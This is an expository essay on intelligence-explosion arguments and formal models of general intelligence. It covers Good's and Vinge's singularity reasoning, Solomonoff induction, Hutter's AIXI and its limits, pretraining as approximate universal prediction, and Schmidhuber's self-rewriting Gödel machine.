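# Could a General Intelligence Run on Formal Reasoning Alone, and What the Answer Means for AI Takeoff

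## The singularity argument and three meanings of a purely mathematical intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which such systems design their own successors and progress becomes far too fast for people to follow. Some writers have pictured such a system as a mathematical object, such as an equation that picks out the best action or a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Critics reply that human-level intelligence needs a large stock of learned facts and heuristics, which are methods that usually work within a reasonable amount of time and computation but carry no guarantee. The dispute is over whether general intelligence rests on a short general algorithm (the simple-core view) or on a great many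 separately acquired skills, facts and heuristics (the accumulated-content view). The answer bears on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, because a designer might improve a short algorithm all at once, while a large stock of content might have to grow piece by piece.

### Machines that design machines

The argument for a singularity goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively",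 by which Good meant far faster than ever before. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines good for information retrieval and uninspired poetry, though he thought the odds were against such a ceiling.

Later writers quote a shorter version, from Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, repeated the passage and added a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems roughly at the pace of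 natural selection, whereas people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such experiments even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Based on hardware trends, he said he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030.

A machine that designs better than people do can build a successor better than any that people could build, but Good's reasoning doesn't guarantee that later improvements will be as large. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing premise a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also considered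 a case in which a 10 percent gain leads to only 5 percent in the next generation, 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. Intelligence then keeps increasing but never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Whether there is an explosion depends on which of these patterns holds, and Good's definition doesn't settle that.

### Infinitely many doublings in 48 months

A second version of the argument concerns speed, and here the arithmetic is explicit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, put it in its best-known form in 1996, in an essay that both Chalmers and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quote. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems take over the research once they match people. The first doubling takes 24 months. The researchers now run twice as fast, so their next two years of work fit into 12 months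 of calendar time, the two years after that into 6, and then into 3. The series 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … has infinitely many terms and a finite sum:

24 / (1 − ½) = 48 months.

After n doublings, 48 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months have passed. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about a day and a half of the 48 months remains. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to happen in that time.

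Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, had reached a similar result by a different route. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members and setting the human community at 1. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys and R for the rate of spending on AI researchers. Two equations link them:

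dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first gives the rate at which money turns into new researchers. By the second, computing power per dollar grows faster the more researchers there are. If c stayed at 1, computing power per dollar would double every four years, which fixes A at 0.1733. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Growth here depends on the square of c, and for any positive R the community becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas ordinary exponential growth is proportional to c and never reaches infinity. If each year's budget would buy, at the starting price, a tenth of the human community's capacity (R = 0.1), the wait is about 11 years. With ten times that budget it is a little over four and a half years, and with a tenth of it a little over 21, so a hundredfold difference in spending changes the wait by less than a factor of five.

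Neither Solomonoff nor Yudkowsky took the infinity literally. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He identified the likely weak spot as the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, with only past performance as a reason to expect more. He settled for growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In the mailing-list message *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called his own series an illustration of positive feedback and said that it did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He added that it included increases in speed but not in intelligence.

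### Faster thinking and better thinking

That omission matters because Vinge called a mind that only runs faster "weakly" superhuman and kept "strong" superhumanity for a mind that thinks better. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thought would produce a single human insight.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes the distinction more exact. If an agent and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, their interactions do not change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own thinking. Its decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to what it can work out from a fixed amount of information. In noughts and crosses, for example, many players already know a perfect strategy, so a machine that thinks a million times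 faster would make the same moves sooner.

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence explosions as logically independent, since either could happen without the other. They can also occur together. If machines double their speed and become 10 percent more intelligent every two years of their own time, both quantities pass every finite level within 48 months of external time. But when the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, they are only about 2.6 times as intelligent, and that figure assumes the proportionality thesis and a sensible scale for intelligence. Hutter shows that a chess program approaching perfect play can appear to grow infinitely intelligent if its intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is its skill and perfect play counts as 1.

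### What "purely mathematical" can mean

The singularity argument leaves open what kind of machine does the designing. Good suspected that the machine might need random-looking networks like the brain's, and that its training would resemble a baby's. Solomonoff expected the critical bottleneck to be a general theory of problem solving, and he doubted that a large collection of programs, each holding the facts of one field, could substitute for it. A purely mathematical intelligence is a separate idea, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

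It can mean a mathematically specified agent, one for which an equation says which action is best. AIXI, Hutter's equation for a maximally intelligent agent, is the standard example. Such an agent needs a rule for learning, and the usual one is Bayesian updating. The agent gives each hypothesis H a starting probability, its prior, and revises it on evidence E by Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

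Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a coin has two heads and a 99 percent chance that it is fair. A two-headed coin always gives five heads in a row, while a fair one does so once in 32 tries on average. After five heads, the probability that the coin has two heads rises to about 24 percent, and after ten, to about 91 percent. If the prior had been zero, no number of heads would have raised it. According to an account on Gizmodo, Good, a Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason, so that he could still learn from evidence.

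The phrase can also mean a proof-based agent, which acts or rewrites itself only after proving that doing so is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is the best-known design. Such an agent relies on formal reasoning, which derives conclusions by explicit rules, so that each step can be checked without judging what the symbols mean. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that if a consistent set of axioms includes basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program, then some statement in its language can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Stronger axioms may settle that statement, but they leave others open. A second theorem shows that such axioms also cannot prove their own consistency. A change could therefore be a real improvement even though a proof-based agent cannot prove that it is.

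Finally, people may mean a mathematics-only system, one trained or competent only in mathematics. Good described an early example that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal. It did so by showing that the triangle is congruent to its mirror image, BOA, whereas a textbook might add a line down the middle. The label describes only the subject matter, and such a system may find its proofs by trained guesswork, while AIXI need not prove theorems at all.

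### Consistent, computable, likely

We can ask of each meaning whether the idea is consistent, whether a machine could carry it out with real resources, and whether it is a likely route to AGI. Chess shows how much the answers can differ. A perfect way to play exists, since a player could in principle search every line to the end of the game. But Hutter points out that this search is infeasible, and no strong player, human or machine, has learned the game by completing it.

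Whether a machine could carry it out depends partly on computability. A problem is computable if some program solves every case of it in finite time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some problems are not computable, including the problem of determining, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a perfect tester existed, one could write a program that runs the tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester would be wrong about that program. AIXI is also incomputable, though Hutter holds that real agents can get closer and closer to it.

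A computable problem may still be intractable, or out of reach with realistic resources. The usual warning sign is NP-hardness. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. One example is finding values for a list of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of logical conditions. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer trying a billion billion of them each second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Most specialists expect that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness also describes the hardest cases, and heuristics often solve large practical ones. It is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a system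 can guarantee answers than to doubt that it can find useful ones.

The three questions call for different evidence. A theorem can show that an agent is inconsistent or incomputable, but it gives little evidence about which research programme will get to AGI first. The first two questions hardly arise for mathematics-only systems, because such systems exist and run. It is still unknown whether competence in mathematics carries over to everything else that people do. The doubt about the Gödel machine is mostly about resources. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented one and that there were large practical obstacles to doing so.

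### Why "every program is formal" does not settle the matter

A computer can follow exact rules at every step and still output a conclusion that it has not proved. The argument that any AGI on a computer will run on formal reasoning by definition, because every program is a formal object, therefore confuses the steps of a computation with the steps of an argument. A neural network, for example, turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers that were adjusted in training. Suppose a network takes in a medical scan and gives a 93 percent probability that a growth is harmless. One can prove that the network's numbers, applied to this scan, yield 0.93, but they don't provide a proof that the growth is harmless, and the arithmetic would be just as correct if it were not. A proof assistant, by contrast, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.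 If the premises are true and the checker is sound, the conclusion of any proof it accepts is also true.

Good had made a similar observation by 1959, suggesting that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. Chalmers makes a related point about brains. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, denied that the brain is a system that follows rules for symbols, and Chalmers replies that it may still be a mechanism that engineers could copy. A computer simulation of such a brain would be formal in the sense that every program is, including a simulation of the weather. In that sense, a general intelligence could trivially run on formal reasoning alone. The more useful question is whether valid derivation could do what learned judgement does in people.

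AI researchers have long disagreed about a similar question. In the mid-1970s Roger Schank, who worked on programs that handle everyday language, began to call his own side "scruffy" and the other side "neat". Neats such as John McCarthy built on logic and hoped that one formal framework would extend to general intelligence. Scruffies combined whatever methods worked, wrote in much of the knowledge by hand and tested as they went. *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain* (1991) describes the symbolic programme as a search for primitive elements and logical relations that mirror those of the world. The two camps match the simple-core and accumulated-content views only roughly, because a neat may rely on a learning rule that has nothing to do with proof, and a system with one tidy learning rule may end up full of untidy content. Marvin Minsky of MIT, the most prominent scruffy, wanted systems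 built from diverse parts, including both symbolic components and neural networks. In his introduction to Minsky's *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991), Patrick Winston observed that a scientific education leads people to expect a compact explanation of everything, including intelligence, and warned that AI has no counterpart to Maxwell's equations.

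## An equation for the best possible agent

Hutter's AIXI comes closest to the compact equation that Winston warned people not to expect. It combines Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the decision theory rule of choosing the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the model, presents an agent with no adjustable parameters. The only assumption about the agent's environment is that it follows some computable probability distribution.

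### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Its hypotheses are all the programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. No program forms the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. These weights form the universal prior. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior favours simple explanations without excluding any computable one.

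Suppose that "always 1" takes 5 bits to describe and "fair coin" takes 3. Their starting weights are 2⁻⁵ and 2⁻³, so "fair coin" has four times the weight of "always 1". Every 1 in the data halves the weight of "fair coin" but leaves the weight of "always 1" unchanged, because "always 1" gave that symbol a probability of 1. After two 1s, the weights are equal. After ten, the weights are 2⁻⁵ for "always 1" and 2⁻¹³ for "fair coin", a ratio of 256 to 1. The predictor averages the two forecasts by weight, so it gives another 1 a probability of (256 × 1 + 1 × ½)/257, or about 99.8 percent. If a 0 comes instead, the weight of "always 1" drops to zero permanently.

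The weight 2⁻¹³ also corresponds to a program length of 13 bits. "Fair coin" can be a 3-bit program that copies out whatever bits follow it, so printing ten 1s this way takes those 3 bits and ten more, whereas the rule "always 1" takes only 5. In this sense, Solomonoff induction compares ways to compress the data.

The method learns quickly because each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, provided the predictor always guesses the symbol with more weight behind it. The total weight starts at no more than 1. If a program of N bits generates the sequence, the total can't fall below 2^(−N), the weight of that program, so the predictor makes at most N mistakes. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that generates an endless film. If the shortest version of the program has a million bits, the predictor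 makes at most a million mistakes and then predicts every later bit correctly.

If a source is random, like a coin, nobody can predict every symbol, so the result limits the error in the predictor's probabilities instead. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the possible symbols. Over an infinite sequence, the expected total error is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where μ is the true source and K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. For the 3-bit coin, the limit is about 2.1.

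Program lengths depend on the universal machine, also called the reference machine. But any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter program. Switching machines therefore changes every length by at most the size of the interpreter, and raises the limit on errors by at most a constant.

### Adding actions and rewards

AIXI extends this method to an agent that acts. In each cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. In noughts and crosses, to take the example in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), the reward could be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A hypothesis is now a program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts. AIXI's next action is

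aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal machine, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that would print exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that got one of them wrong. This is equivalent to Bayesian updating, except that Bayes' theorem would also divide by the total probability of the past. That number is the same for every action, so omitting it doesn't affect which is best.

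The bracket adds up the rewards from now until cycle m, the horizon, after which rewards no longer count. Each Σ(e) averages over percepts, which the agent doesn't control, and each max(a) picks the best of the actions it can choose. They alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The "arg max" gives the best first action, not the amount of reward it brings. Other versions have no fixed horizon and give later rewards steadily less weight.

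A small betting game shows what the planning adds. Suppose "fair coin" and "always 1" are the only hypotheses, at the starting odds of 4 to 1. In each round the agent can take a safe reward of 0.7 or bet on a 1, which pays 1 if the symbol is 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the symbol only if it bets. In the first round the chance of a 1 is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so with a horizon of one round the agent plays safe. Over six rounds, playing safe earns 4.2. Betting until the first 0 and then playing safe earns 4.245 on average, because a fair coin soon produces a 0, while under "always 1" each bet earns 0.3 more than the safe reward. Over five rounds, playing safe throughout is slightly better, by 3.5 to 3.49.

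The equation needs no separate term for curiosity, because the agent explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward within the horizon than it gives up by exploring. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

### A score for intelligence

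In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and μ is a computable environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score. An agent that earns half the possible reward in an environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long, and nothing elsewhere, scores 1/16. An agent that earns all the possible reward in a 5-bit environment, and nothing elsewhere, scores 1/32.

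AIXI has the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure, because its equation maximises this weighted average. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that the score stays below 1 because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. Intelligence on this scale therefore has an upper limit, which Hutter has used to question the idea of an unlimited intelligence explosion.

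### What the proofs establish

The central theorem is that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. No agent, including AIXI, can get the best result in every environment. For example, one world might have two doors, where the left one leads to full reward forever, the right one leads to none, and there is no way back. A second world might be identical except that the doors are swapped. Whichever door an agent tries first, it gets the worst possible result in one of the two worlds. Genewein and colleagues add that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests.

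Another of AIXI's guarantees is weaker than it sounds. *A Gentle Introduction* calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent performs better in all possible environments. More precisely, no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, a property known as Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, even one that never does anything, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that picks its actions at random. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment leads to the first point where their actions differ, then gives full reward forever for the policy's action and none for the rival's. The rival therefore does worse in that environment.

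Hutter was already cautious about AIXI before this result. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), he found the case for prediction forceful but wrote that the results for AIXI were not yet strong enough "to allay all doubts". *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) bases the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent general-purpose agent on theoretical arguments with "partial proofs". Three years later, Leike and Hutter reviewed the proposed notions of optimality. They found none that AIXI satisfies, that rules out at least one policy, and that doesn't depend on the reference machine.

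### Why no computer can run AIXI

To calculate the sum over programs, a computer would have to determine which of them will eventually print the right percepts and which will run forever without doing so. Turing's result on halting rules out a general test for this. A computer can get closer to the true sum by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close it is.

Computable approximations of Solomonoff induction lack more than precision. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who found that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. Legg has also proved that a program able to predict all sequences up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies can score as close to AIXI as one likes, which seems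 to conflict with these results. Their proof stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and lets the agent do anything afterwards, because later rewards count for so little. A simple program could look up actions in this finite table, but filling it in would require AIXI's decisions, and the number of histories it must cover grows exponentially with k.

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which uses only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Before using a program, AIXItl must find a proof that the program's estimate of its future reward is never too high. In each cycle it runs all the programs that have passed this test and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. The time per cycle grows as t × 2^l. With l = 100, about a dozen typed characters, 2^l is about 10³⁰, the same number that made searching through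 100 true-or-false variables infeasible. Each further bit doubles the time. This severely limits the prospect of reaching AGI by running AIXItl on better hardware, because a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more bits.

Practical approximations shrink the set of hypotheses. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that it replaces Solomonoff induction with context tree weighting, an efficient method that predicts each symbol from the few symbols before it. It also replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. The same program learned by trial and error, without being told the rules, to play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simplified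 Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze.

In 2011 it was notable that one general design could learn several games, but the games were small, and the program got its speed by giving up universality. Solomonoff induction covers every computable pattern, while context tree weighting can't represent a pattern that depends on something further back than its tree reaches. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

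### When the reference machine is badly chosen

A pure predictor with a poorly chosen reference machine makes a limited number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter showed that no such limit holds for AIXI. For an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, they built a universal machine that scrambles the first m actions with random bits before any environment receives them. Every action then has the same expected reward, averaged over the random bits, so all policies are equally good by AIXI's own standard and the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

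Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. A small number ε sets the share of weight left for all other environments. If ε is 0.01, the agent expects less than 0.01 in reward from any departure, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience can't correct this belief, because the environment produces exactly the same percepts as a normal one until the agent departs from the policy.

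Suppose the task is to predict bits, and the imposed policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI would keep following it and earn an average reward of 1/3, while random guesses would earn 1/2. The dogmatic machine needn't look very strange by the usual test, because with ε at 0.01, a program written for the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike added a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

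A predictor eventually overcomes a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent may never do so, because it doesn't see what would have followed from the actions it didn't take. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour but may stay ignorant of everything else.

One reply is that a natural machine would avoid the trouble. The two example machines are indeed contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting each machine according to how easily others simulate it, but found that the procedure has no stable solution.

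Another remedy is to force the agent to explore, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But the agent must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to think are disastrous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best that is possible from its current position. An agent caught in an inescapable trap can therefore meet the standard by doing as well as the trap allows.

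Genewein and colleagues suggest a third option, which is to train an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This may well be the most practical answer, but it changes what AIXI can be evidence for. Although the equation stays short, much of the agent's competence in our world comes from the data behind its prior, so a defender of the accumulated-content view could accept all of this.

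### Putting the agent inside its world

AIXI is uncomputable but all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or another agent of the same kind. The agent treats its own decisions as coming from outside the world, and if two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has a hypothesis that correctly describes the other. This is a flaw in a theory of general intelligence, since real agents are parts of the world and often deal with others like themselves.

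*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, offers a reply. Its agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe that includes the agent, so its actions are also evidence about what kind of universe it is in. The true universe must be among the hypotheses for the predictions to be right, and the paper ensures this with a reflective oracle. This earlier invention is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that consult the same device. A program that does the opposite of what is predicted, like the one in Turing's proof, would defeat an ordinary predictor. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random with suitable odds, so that the program's behaviour is also random and the predicted probabilities are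 correct.

The change affects what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players are identical copies, an agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's will defect. The embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

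The embedded theory answers the objection that AIXI can't coherently be part of its own world. It doesn't make AIXI easier to compute, because no program can fully implement a reflective oracle.

### Is pretraining an approximation of universal prediction?

Large language models begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Genewein and colleagues argue that one can view pretraining as "a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression" that improves with scale. If they are right, AIXI's theory of learning describes the ideal that existing systems are moving towards.

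Compression and prediction are equivalent tasks. If a model gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, a good code based on the model needs −log₂ p bits for that symbol. A probability of one half takes 1 bit, and the 99.8 percent from the earlier example takes about 0.003. Pretraining adjusts the network to lower this same quantity, known as log-loss.

Now suppose the network is trained on sequences from many sources, each picked at random with fixed probabilities, and is never told which source a sequence came from. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the sources, which updates the weight it gives each source as the sequence unfolds. A network that reaches this minimum therefore predicts as if it applied Bayes' theorem, though nobody programmed the theorem into it. If the sources are random programs for a universal machine, the mixture is Solomonoff's.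 *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) develops this interpretation for large language models.

Grau-Moya and colleagues had tested the idea on a small scale. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained several kinds of network, in three sizes, on outputs of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks had a lower loss than a benchmark based on the length of the generating program, which was not part of the networks' input. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this benchmark rather loose, but there is no exact figure to use instead because nobody can compute Solomonoff induction.

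The clearest success came on a simpler kind of data, where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Context tree weighting is provably optimal for such data. The largest transformer, a network of the type behind today's language models, matched the algorithm's predictions almost exactly. This is good evidence that ordinary training can find a fairly simple Bayesian mixture.

The evidence for universality is weaker. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, performed better. Training transformers on random programs improved their accuracy on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but only slightly. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction.

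In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) asked how much of the theory still holds when a predictor only approximates the ideal. If the predictor's excess loss over the whole sequence is η bits, its extra squared error is at most η × ln 2 when averaged over environments according to the prior. In a single environment with prior weight w, however, this error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

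If η = 0.01 and an environment has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error there is at most about 14. Li and Teng's formula allows about 7,900 for the approximate predictor. Their proof uses a predictor that matches the ideal one except after one rare opening, where it guesses as if by tossing a coin. This flaw hardly affects the average loss, but it ruins thousands of predictions in the environment that always begins with that opening. The theorem shows only that such predictors exist, and trained networks may not fail this way. The paper is a recent preprint, and Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they say they checked and revised.

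By the same formula, if a developer devotes 1 percent of the training data to a rare environment and η stays the same, the limit on the predictor's error there falls from about 7,900 to about 9. An approximate predictor therefore depends far more than the ideal one on what its developers include in the training data. It is also more sensitive to the choice of reference machine. For the average over environments, an interpreter of c bits adds only a constant to the ideal predictor's error, but it multiplies η by up to 4^c in Li and Teng's limit for the approximate one.

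*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) raises a related doubt. Large pretrained models compress data very well, but they do worse than standard compression programs once the size of the model itself is counted. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained much smaller transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound to find a size at which the models could compete. These small models could handle several kinds of data if they had trained on them, but generally transferred poorly to other kinds. Large models transfer better. This suggests that the generality of large models comes with a great deal of stored content and is not simply a product of the training rule. The result doesn't refute the comparison with Solomonoff induction, because a predictor can be good without being short.

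The claim therefore holds in a limited form. Pretraining pushes a network towards the Bayesian mixture for its own training data, and the broader the data, the closer this may come to universal prediction. Human text is also very different from the output of random programs, which hardly ever resembles a chess program or the works of Shakespeare. Grau-Moya and colleagues count this as an advantage of language models, since people wrote the training data and it fits the tasks that people care about.

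AIXI also plans, but pretraining supplies only the predictor. Genewein and colleagues suggest adding explicit search and planning, and they leave open how far current AI agents, or models trained further with rewards, already do this. AIXI is also a learning algorithm that keeps learning as long as it runs, whereas a finished model usually has fixed parameters, so AIXI should be compared with a network together with its training procedure. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models, and they call the theoretical arguments for taking the current approach beyond AGI "neither complete nor conclusive".

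## Agents that act only on proof

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, relies on proofs to decide which programs it can use. But its code for finding proofs is fixed, so it can never make its own search faster. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed an agent that can rewrite any of its code, including the code that looks for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

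### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other is the proof searcher. The machine's goal is a utility function u, which in the standard case is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher works from axioms that the designer writes in advance. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory. Others cover the rewards and costs of various events, what the designer knows about the environment, and the rules of probability. One axiom states u. The rest give the initial contents of memory, including the text of the machine's own software. That software also contains the axioms, but this circularity is harmless because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

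The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, called proof techniques, instead of listing proofs one by one. A technique can add an axiom to its proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line, or record what it reads in memory as a fact. As in a proof assistant, no instruction can add an invalid line. Another instruction proposes a rewrite, and a final one checks whether the proof has reached the theorem the machine needs.

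Each technique gets a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of its length. If the right technique is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, the search takes roughly a billion steps, about a million times as many. For a 100-bit technique, the search takes about 10³⁰ times as many steps as the technique itself. The same exponential growth makes AIXItl impractical. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can prove that a faster searcher would be better and switch to it. However, it has to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

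The theorem that permits a rewrite, called the target theorem, has the form

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the current program at time t).

The right-hand side includes everything the current program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose 100 days remain and the current program earns 1 unit of reward a day. The searcher has found a rewrite that earns 2 a day but deletes the searcher, so switching would earn 200. If the searcher would find a rewrite worth 3 a day after ten more days, waiting would earn 10 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 280, so the target theorem is false. A rewrite that earns 2 a day and keeps the searcher running would earn 10 × 2 + 90 × 3 = 290, so the machine should switch to it at once.

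Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly. If the machine has proved the target theorem, switching now has higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but it is optimal only relative to the chosen utility function, axioms and searcher, so the new program may not be the best possible one.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which isn't quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. If one wrongly states that a certain road is always clear, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

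### Improvements that have no findable proof

The machine cannot prove some real improvements from its own axioms. Suppose that part of its software spends a tenth of its time looking for a contradiction in those axioms, and that finding one would bring an enormous reward. If the axioms are consistent, the search will never succeed, and deleting it would free the time for something useful. But to prove that the deletion is an improvement, the machine would have to prove that its axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

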